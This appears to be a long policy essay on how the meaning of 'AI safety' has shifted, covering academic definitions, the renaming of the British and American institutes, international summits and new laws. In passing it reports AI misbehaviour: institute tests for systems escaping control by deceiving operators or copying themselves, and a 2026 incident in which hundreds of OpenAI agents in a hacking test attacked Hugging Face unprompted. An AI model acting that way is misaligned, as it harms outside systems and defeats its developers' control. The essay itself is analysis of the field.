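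The review shows that research on safe AI systems covered much more than the debate about extinction. It is weaker evidence about who used the term "AI safety", because people worried about extinction often published on web forums or as preprints, which a search for peer-reviewed papers misses. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was itself a preprint. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favor a broad definition but concede that the definition based on catastrophic risk is as old as the phrase.

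Some of the people who had welcomed a broader name came to regret it. They began to say "existential safety" when they meant preventing extinction, and "alignment" for the problem of giving a powerful system the right goals. The insider essay mentions a researcher who recently said he did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff", and suggests he might have said the opposite five years earlier.

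### New kinds of harm and milder harms

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes this growth as "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of words for harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression between children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word then grew horizontally to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague at work, and vertically to cover milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act that nobody intended.

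Fearnley and Habli compare the broader use of "safety" in AI with its usual meaning in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Horizontal growth extends the term to other kinds of harm, such as the injustice when a hiring program rejects qualified women because it learned from biased records. A traditional safety engineer would not have considered this a central concern. Vertical growth extends the term to harms to health that are less severe than the injuries and trauma engineers usually count, such as when a chatbot leaves a lonely user more anxious.

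Fearnley and Habli also classify existential risk as horizontal growth, meaning the addition of a new kind of harm, but this depends on the starting point. If we start from the Puerto Rico conference, extinction was the original concern and biased hiring was added later. It also seems odd to call the death of everyone a new kind of harm when safety already covers the death of one factory worker. They answer that existential risk includes the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. That explains why some of the scenarios are new, but not the ones in which everybody dies.

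They do not say whether widening the concept is good or bad overall. A wider concept can encourage developers to state which harms they have considered and why, but it can also cause disputes and lose its meaning. They quote John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complaining that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Sartori made much the same complaint about words that exclude nothing.

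### Every harm or only catastrophes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They argue that this definition excludes more than it seems to. Work on who may legitimately hold power over others, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on using AI to improve political representation need not aim to reduce harm, so it can fall outside the field.

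They argue that large and small harms often have the same causes. A language model, for example, can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. They think a boundary between large and small harms would hide these shared causes and separate researchers who could use each other's results.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make their practical argument by comparing three imaginary research communities. The first supports whatever work is expected to reduce the most harm, the second only work on future catastrophes, and the third only work that uses engineering methods. The second and third would automatically pass over some useful projects. Critics may worry that work on catastrophes would lose out under the broad definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first wherever it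 reduced more harm.

The comparison almost has to favor the broad definition, because someone who can choose from a whole list can't do worse than someone restricted to part of it, provided that both choose well. But real funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that technical work is easier to assess on systems that already exist. An agency that has to show results every year might therefore pay for tests of bias and neglect a danger that has not yet appeared, just as donors to primary health care preferred vaccines. The broad definition may suit a research field better than it suits an office with a fixed budget.

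Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' lending software fair are different problems that need different names. Albergotti agrees, and argues by analogy that nobody would want the American workplace safety agency also to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that work on bioweapons risks would lose support if people associated it with arguments about diversity. According to the insider essay, the Trump administration and technology interests later used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment and extinction.

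These are good reasons to have two names, but they don't settle which problem should keep the name "AI safety". Most people outside the field would expect "safety" to include a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian.

Some advocates who work on present harms don't want the name either. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, argues that they should resist it because officials would turn their demands about surveillance and workers' power into audits and reporting rules. He draws on Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration, which promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs. On Murakawa's account, the promise led to modernized police forces and left the state's own violence largely unchallenged. One historical analogy can't show that AI policy will go the same way, but it gives Chen's allies a reason to doubt that sharing the name would help them.

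### The engineers' complaint

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they use the terms of safety engineering without its methods. In safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a technology, and engineers then show whether a system stays within that limit. For instance, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers also grade safety functions by how often they fail when needed, and the strictest grade allows at most one failure in 10,000.

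Khlaaf and Myers West's main example of a borrowed term is the "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set the target, when a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone has already justified. Other proposals are meant to show that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the phrase or giving an acceptable probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that no one can show that a model is safe in general. Aviation regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements. Similarly, a chatbot's good results on general tests do not make it fit to select military targets.

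Their argument is strongest for uses like that one, where the task is known and a failure could kill people. It works less well for new dangers, which may be real before anyone has enough evidence to quantify them. Khlaaf and Myers West reject claims about what future systems might do because nobody can verify them, and they separate the misuse of a technology from the hazards engineers traditionally assess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that engineering has no equivalent of a machine that acts on its own goals, so a strictly engineering definition would exclude research on whether such a machine would seek power.

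Kasirzadeh also starts from safety engineering, but uses it to argue for a wider mandate. She wants AI safety to include computer security, ethics and the study of how people use machines, and to borrow practices from older industries, such as aviation's confidential database of near misses. Legislators could then regulate failures they can observe without first agreeing on the probability of extinction.

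Some critics say that today's remedies will not work on a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft safety also improved step by step, as people learned from failures. But people can build a better aircraft after a crash, while those who fear extinction are worried about a failure after which nobody could try again. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that AI presents fundamentally different challenges, and she would keep unlikely catastrophes on the agenda.

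### Safety and security

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line might garble, so she adds a checksum, a number calculated from the text, which Bob recalculates to check for errors. The checksum won't reveal a change that Eve makes on purpose, because she can calculate a new one for her version. For Bob to detect her changes, Alice needs to add a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

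A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can protect its data well but harm patients because it is biased. Safety and security problems also affect each other, since someone who hacks the car can crash it.

Misuse is harder to classify as safety or security. Suppose a man who intends harm asks a chatbot how to make a poison, and it tells him. Lin and colleagues define AI security as resilience against attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, so their definition clearly covers this case only if he tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safeguards. They report that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts wrote at the request of governments, put such misuse under safety and used "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code. Governments that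 now speak of "AI security" usually mean it to include such misuse.

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as German does with *Sicherheit*. A Chinese official can endorse AI *anquan* without choosing between the two meanings, but an English translator has to pick one word or write both. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that is hard to express in Chinese without an explanation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses both English words together but leaves out military uses of AI, the subject that most concerns Khlaaf and Myers West.

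### One incident under six definitions

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The definitions differ on whether this was a failure of AI safety or security.

| Definition | Does it include the incident? | Reason |
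|---|---|---|
| Accidents, as in the 2016 paper | Yes, if the pictures did harm | Google wanted one result and its design produced another |
| All harms from AI | Yes, if the pictures did harm | Misleading portrayals of social groups can count as harm |
| Catastrophic risk only | No | The pictures threatened nobody's survival |
| Traditional safety engineering | No | They endangered no lives, property or environment |
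| Safety as the absence of unintended harm | Yes, if the pictures did harm | The fault came from the system itself |
| Security as protection from attack | No | Nobody attacked the system |

Every "yes" in the table depends on what counts as harm, which the definitions leave open. A viewer might be misled about history, offended, or just amused. Small changes to the facts would also change the answers. If a user had secretly altered the model to produce the pictures, that would have been a security failure. If an army had used the same generator to train a system that recognizes soldiers, the engineers would have included the case.

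Researchers who care only about catastrophe might still want to study what caused the incident. The model applied a rule to cases its designers had not foreseen, and a more powerful system could do the same with worse results. People who disagree about whether the incident belongs to AI safety could therefore agree to fund research on its cause.

### What the international reports include

The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a series of scientific reports, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered malicious use but also bias, jobs, privacy, the environment and the gap between countries in AI. The first full report, in January 2025, was also broad, but the second, in February 2026, was narrower.

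| Risk | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Unreliable systems and loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Effects on human autonomy | No separate section | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | Dropped |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | Yes | Dropped |
| Gap between countries, market concentration | Yes | No separate section |

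Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say they narrowed the scope of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, after consultation, to "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do. They thought a careful review would be most useful where the science was most uncertain, and they wanted to complement a new United Nations scientific panel that would consider AI's wider effects. Canada's foreign ministry had similarly left poverty and disease to the country's aid agency.

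They also cite the Bletchley declaration, which emphasized the particular risks of the most advanced systems. Tasioulas criticized the same text for including almost every value. The declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, so advocates of broad and narrow definitions can both quote it.

The new scope still covers much more than catastrophe. It includes lost jobs, weaker critical thinking, and loneliness among a small share of the tens of millions of people who use "AI companion" apps. In Fearnley and Habli's terms, Bengio and colleagues removed a horizontal extension (biased decisions) and kept a vertical one (milder psychological harm). They chose risks mainly for being new and uncertain, so they could drop a well-documented harm such as bias even if it had not lessened.

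## What have governments kept, cut and renamed in AI safety since 2023?

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. By June 2025 both governments had dropped "safety" from their institute's name. The British minister responsible said the work would stay the same, while the American one said he was freeing companies from censorship and regulation.

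### Britain's AI Security Institute

The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, affect one person or the whole world, and be physical, psychological, social or economic. But the institute would concentrate on the most advanced systems and study simpler ones only if they had high potential for harm, so it probably would not have studied an ordinary program for sorting job applications.

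The institute planned to start with four kinds of test:

- whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, obtain weapons or run disinformation campaigns;
- how models affect society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination and damage to trust in democracy;
- whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards or steal the model itself;
- whether a system could escape human control, for example by deceiving its operators or copying itself.

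The government backed the wide definition with money and staff. It had put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and it promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030, as long as the need remained. By early 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts.

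Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

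The new remit includes fraud and child abuse, which harm people one at a time, so it is not limited to catastrophes. But it does require someone who intends harm. The institute may study a case in which a fraudster clones a man's voice and robs his mother, but probably not one in which a biased model leads a bank to refuse her a loan.

Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". That claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts second among its four areas and suggested developing techniques to find bias in training data. Both of Kyle's statements could be true only if the institute had never done much about bias in practice.

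The research the institute has published since then mostly supports Kyle's claim of continuity. After the renaming, the AI Security Institute's website listed cyber misuse and safeguards among its research areas, as the name would suggest. It also listed alignment, control and autonomy, which all concern systems that might act against their makers' wishes with no attacker involved. Two more areas were human influence, meaning AI's power to change people's views, and societal resilience.

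The institute's work in 2025 fits that list. In April it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether models can do what they would need to do to copy themselves, such as getting money and computers. In July it started a £15 million fund for outside research on alignment, and its researchers published a study of political persuasion in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with chatbots. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December, included a survey in which a third of respondents had used AI for emotional support in the past year. Some of these projects must have begun under the old name, so the list is better evidence of what the institute now intends. The list has no area for bias, discrimination or privacy.

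The AI Security Institute's research changed much less than its name. It still covers loss of control, manipulation and psychological harm, although the last two are not obviously part of "security". On the government's website, the institute describes its current mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", without mentioning security.

There is a good case for Britain's cuts, because it makes sense for an institute with a fixed budget to start with work nobody else can do. The government made most of this case in the institute's founding paper. It argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge, and that the institute should do research others cannot or do not do. For example, a university can check whether a chatbot gives worse career advice to women, but it can't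 lawfully find out whether the chatbot's instructions for a nerve agent would work.

Kyle's own reasons were more political. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented AI as a way out of a decade of slow growth, but only if Britain dealt with the risks. The timing suggests that he was also thinking of the new American administration, which disliked the word "safety" and anything to do with bias, but he did not give that as a reason.

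Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization in London, said he was deeply concerned that ministers had cut bias from the remit. The founding paper had said the new institute would build on the work of his organization, among others. Universities could study bias instead, but they usually have to wait until the public is already using a model, whereas companies give the government's testers access before release. In 2023 the UK government had complained that most testing happened inside the companies, where outsiders could not verify the results.

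Shortly before the renaming, British ministers told Parliament that they would place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems and strengthen the institute's role. They had not introduced a bill by September 2026. This matters more than the new name because the institute can still test models only with the companies' permission.

### Three names for the American institute

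The American starting point was just as broad. In October 2023, President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security. The new US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* says the institute's May 2024 strategy rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

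Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the US AI Safety Institute's outside partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Canada's government had earlier dropped "human security" from its diplomatic language in a similar way.

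On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". It said the center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center kept the voluntary testing agreements with companies, and its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

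Lutnick added tasks that had not been central to the old institute's work. CAISI was to compare American systems with those of adversaries, check the adversaries' systems for back doors and foreign influence, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American products by other governments. The last task is odd for a body that tests products for danger, because it gives the testers a stake in the success of the companies they test.

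The word "demonstrable" is reasonable for a measurement agency. It keeps officials from spending public money on speculation, and Khlaaf and Myers West likewise objected to claims nobody can verify. But a new kind of failure is not demonstrable until it happens or somebody builds a test for it. Britain had given its institute the opposite instruction, to "minimise surprise". Lutnick's list of tasks did not include loss of control, which became the main subject of debate in Washington a year later.

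The American program also kept testing for political bias, at least in Chinese models. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and reported that its models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party claims four times as often as American models did.

Much of the technical work continued. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models with their safeguards reduced or removed (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allowed testing in classified settings. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, still held the title of head of AI safety.

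The center's independence and standing suffered more than its research. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. CAISI had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the government imposed export controls on them, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president.

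That episode makes it harder to claim that Washington lost interest in dangerous AI. Export controls have legal force, which the center's tests never had. The government was willing to act strongly against a model, but it worked through trade law and the president's circle rather than the office it had created to understand such models.

Estimates of the US center's budget vary. It received $10 million in each of three fiscal years, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the current figure at $11 million, and the think tank IFP gives an operating budget of $15 million. According to Transformer, the center's British counterpart has more than three times its staff and almost six times its funding. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the American allocation at an eighth of the British budget. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, just under $90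 million and $80 million, if the first is based on the $15 million estimate for the US center and the second on $10 million.

The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year and to cut NIST's overall budget by more than a quarter, excluding projects that Congress added. Gates and Szakal list speeding up innovation and the worldwide adoption of American AI as the first purpose of the increase, followed by testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and analyzing Chinese models. House members also cited America's lead in AI when they supported the agency in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A narrower name and a patriotic purpose may bring in more money than "safety" did.

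By November 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reports that the center had no permanent director and that, according to two former officials, the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress unwelcome findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center the attention and money it has lacked.

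The four signs show how differently the two institutes have fared.

| Sign | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Safety" until February 2025, then "security" | "Safety" until June 2025, then "standards and innovation", then "super intelligence" |
| Stated scope | Lost bias and freedom of speech; gained crime | Lost most social harms; gained foreign models and resistance to foreign rules |
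| Resources | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10–15 million a year, with $28 million requested |
| Work on components | Continues on misuse, loss of control and manipulation | Testing continues, but the center no longer publishes its assessments |

Both countries replaced the old label with a new one that covers fewer harms, which combines substitution and narrowing. Money does not explain the British cut very well, because bias was cheap to study and the government did not blame the budget. Changes of government fit the timing better. But Labour dropped a label it had promised to strengthen a few months earlier, so hostility to a predecessor can't be the whole explanation in Britain.

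### A network named after its method

The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

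The new name doesn't refer to any danger. This is useful in practice because governments that disagree about whether bias is a safety problem can still agree on how to run a fair test. The members' stated reasons already differ. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the network as a way to build public trust so that more people adopt AI. NIST lists American aims that include promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence". Both governments can pursue those aims by comparing notes on automated tests, as their officials did in San Diego.

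The network, which Britain now coordinates, has to decide which capabilities are worth measuring. The word "safety" used to give its members a shared, if vague, basis for deciding. Now they have to decide test by test or follow the best-funded member's choices.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have also held four large summits on AI, and the titles moved away from safety at each step.

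| Summit | Risks and problems in the main text |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation; also fairness, bias and privacy |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons and systems that evade human oversight, in the ministers' statement; also inclusion and innovation |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use and effects on work |
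| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, skills and energy use; security in general terms |

In 2023, the term "AI safety" covered both social harms and dangerous capabilities. Governments have since divided these concerns between different meetings and offices. The institutes still work on dangerous capabilities but have dropped social harms, while the summits still cover subjects such as work and access but have dropped weapons and loss of control.

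About 60 countries, including China and India, supported the Paris text on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but some found it too broad and too mild, and the United States and Britain did not sign. A British spokesperson complained that it did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier.

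Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China and more than 80 other countries and organizations. By then the text contained little that any government would reject. Its passage on secure and trusted AI supports voluntary measures by industry and does not single out any catastrophe. This is roughly what one would expect when a group of governments that decides by consensus triples in size. The UN treated human security similarly, and many governments accepted it most readily as a matter of development.

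France and India had reasons to shift their summits' focus away from extreme risks. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, and for a government whose schools have few computers, being left out of AI may be more pressing than losing control of it. The hosts also didn't need to repeat the scientific discussion of those risks, because Bengio's expert reports already provided one. But a report can't commit a government to anything. In Seoul, 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and governments didn't turn such promises into duties at either later summit.

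### What the new laws cover

Legislators did create duties for a short list of harms. The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. In July 2025, independent experts completed a code of practice that explains how to meet these obligations. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way to show compliance. The code's chapter on the most powerful models is titled "Safety and Security". Elon Musk's xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code.

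In the United States, California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its first version set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, but legislators later amended the act to follow California's definition closely.

| Harm | EU code | California and New York |
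|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | No |
| Bias and other harms to rights | Only if the developer's own review finds a risk of that scale | No |
| Minimum size | No fixed number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |

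The definitions differ most over who is to blame. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write software that shuts down a chain of hospitals. The European code covers this because the model helped people carry out a serious attack. California's clause on cyberattacks does not obviously cover it, because people directed the attack throughout. The clause would apply if an AI agent had chosen the hospitals and launched the attack unsupervised, and if the damage was large enough.

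Short lists are attractive here for the same reason they were in the landmine treaty. A company can check whether it trained a model above a given size, and a court can count the injured. Under a duty to prevent "harm from AI", the company would not know what it had to do, and its lawyers would have a good argument that the law was too vague to enforce.

Governments addressed other AI harms in other laws, mostly without using the word "safety". An amendment to Illinois's human rights act has, since January 2026, barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, promotion or dismissal. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for software that employers use to choose or manage workers. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a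 valid request.

Two weeks after SB 53, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, which covers human-like "companion" chatbots. Companies that offer these chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine whenever a reasonable person might be misled. The companies must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide and remind children to take a break at least every three hours.

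People injured by a company's violation of California's chatbot law can sue the company, but only the state's attorney general can go to court under SB 53. Individuals therefore have a stronger remedy for the less dramatic harm, and separating that harm from the broad concept of AI safety did not weaken protection against it. Howard-Hassmann argued similarly for leaving torture and hunger to human rights law, under which victims can make claims.

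Separate laws are limited because they apply only after a product has reached a workplace or a child's phone, and only where a legislature has passed one. Employers in all 50 states may use a general-purpose model that judges women's job applications more harshly. Illinois can punish an employer in Chicago for relying on it, but no American agency is responsible for checking the model for that bias before its developer releases it. Biden's order had at least suggested such a role, and the British institute's founding paper had listed it.

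### "Super intelligence"

In June 2026 the Trump administration's main concern about frontier models was still hacking. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opened with the administration's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (2026) explains that officials would use the time to look for and address cybersecurity threats.

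A month later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a test of hacking skills had joined the attack without being told to. The new names depended partly on separating misuse from accident, and this case doesn't fit neatly into either. It was a cyberattack, which made it a security matter, but the attacker was a product that had escaped its maker's control.

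Politicians soon used the older vocabulary again. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a House hearing that week that "the loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent CAISI's mission was, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more money. In June, a House committee had unanimously approved Obernolte's bill to give the center a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the center needed closer to $100 million and had proposed an amendment for that sum, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would require.

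On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, commission outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to make sure any problems are fixed. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the dangers named in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unauthorized access to technical systems.

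Alignment is the important addition because it concerns what a model does when nobody is misusing it, which Lutnick left out of CAISI's tasks in 2025. The dangers named do not include bias, jobs or effects on children. The incidents brought back the oldest part of AI safety without the parts added later. The accord is also voluntary, or "morally binding" in the official phrase, so a company that breaks its promises faces embarrassment but no penalty.

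Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. He considers "artificial" misleading, and the order presents the new term as a better expression of the technology's promise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers such as Bostrom (2014) have used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that far surpasses people. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, instead covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it covers spam filters.

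This is an unusually clear case of what Sartori called conceptual stretching. The term once referred to a hypothetical system but now covers millions of existing programs, so it no longer distinguishes dangerous systems from harmless ones. Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague in Congress have proposed banning the development of superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A citizen who reads about their bill and then visits a federal website could reasonably wonder whether the ban would cover ordinary software such as spam filters.

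The confusion could be temporary. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the order gave officials 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which might separate the most powerful systems from the rest. The Super Intelligence Force is a White House group with 120 days to recommend what the government should do. It will consider cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report hacks and breaches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The idea of existing mandates suggests that an intelligence chief will probably look first for foreign enemies and stolen secrets, although the agents at OpenAI were not foreign enemies or stolen secrets.

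The new term has only partly caught on abroad. In September Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue, but China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two governments can hold the same talks under different names, much as they could endorse AI *anquan* without deciding whether it meant safety or security.

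ABC News reported that by early November the Trump administration had not said how it would check whether companies were keeping their promises under the accord. For now, the outside assessors will be people the companies have hired.
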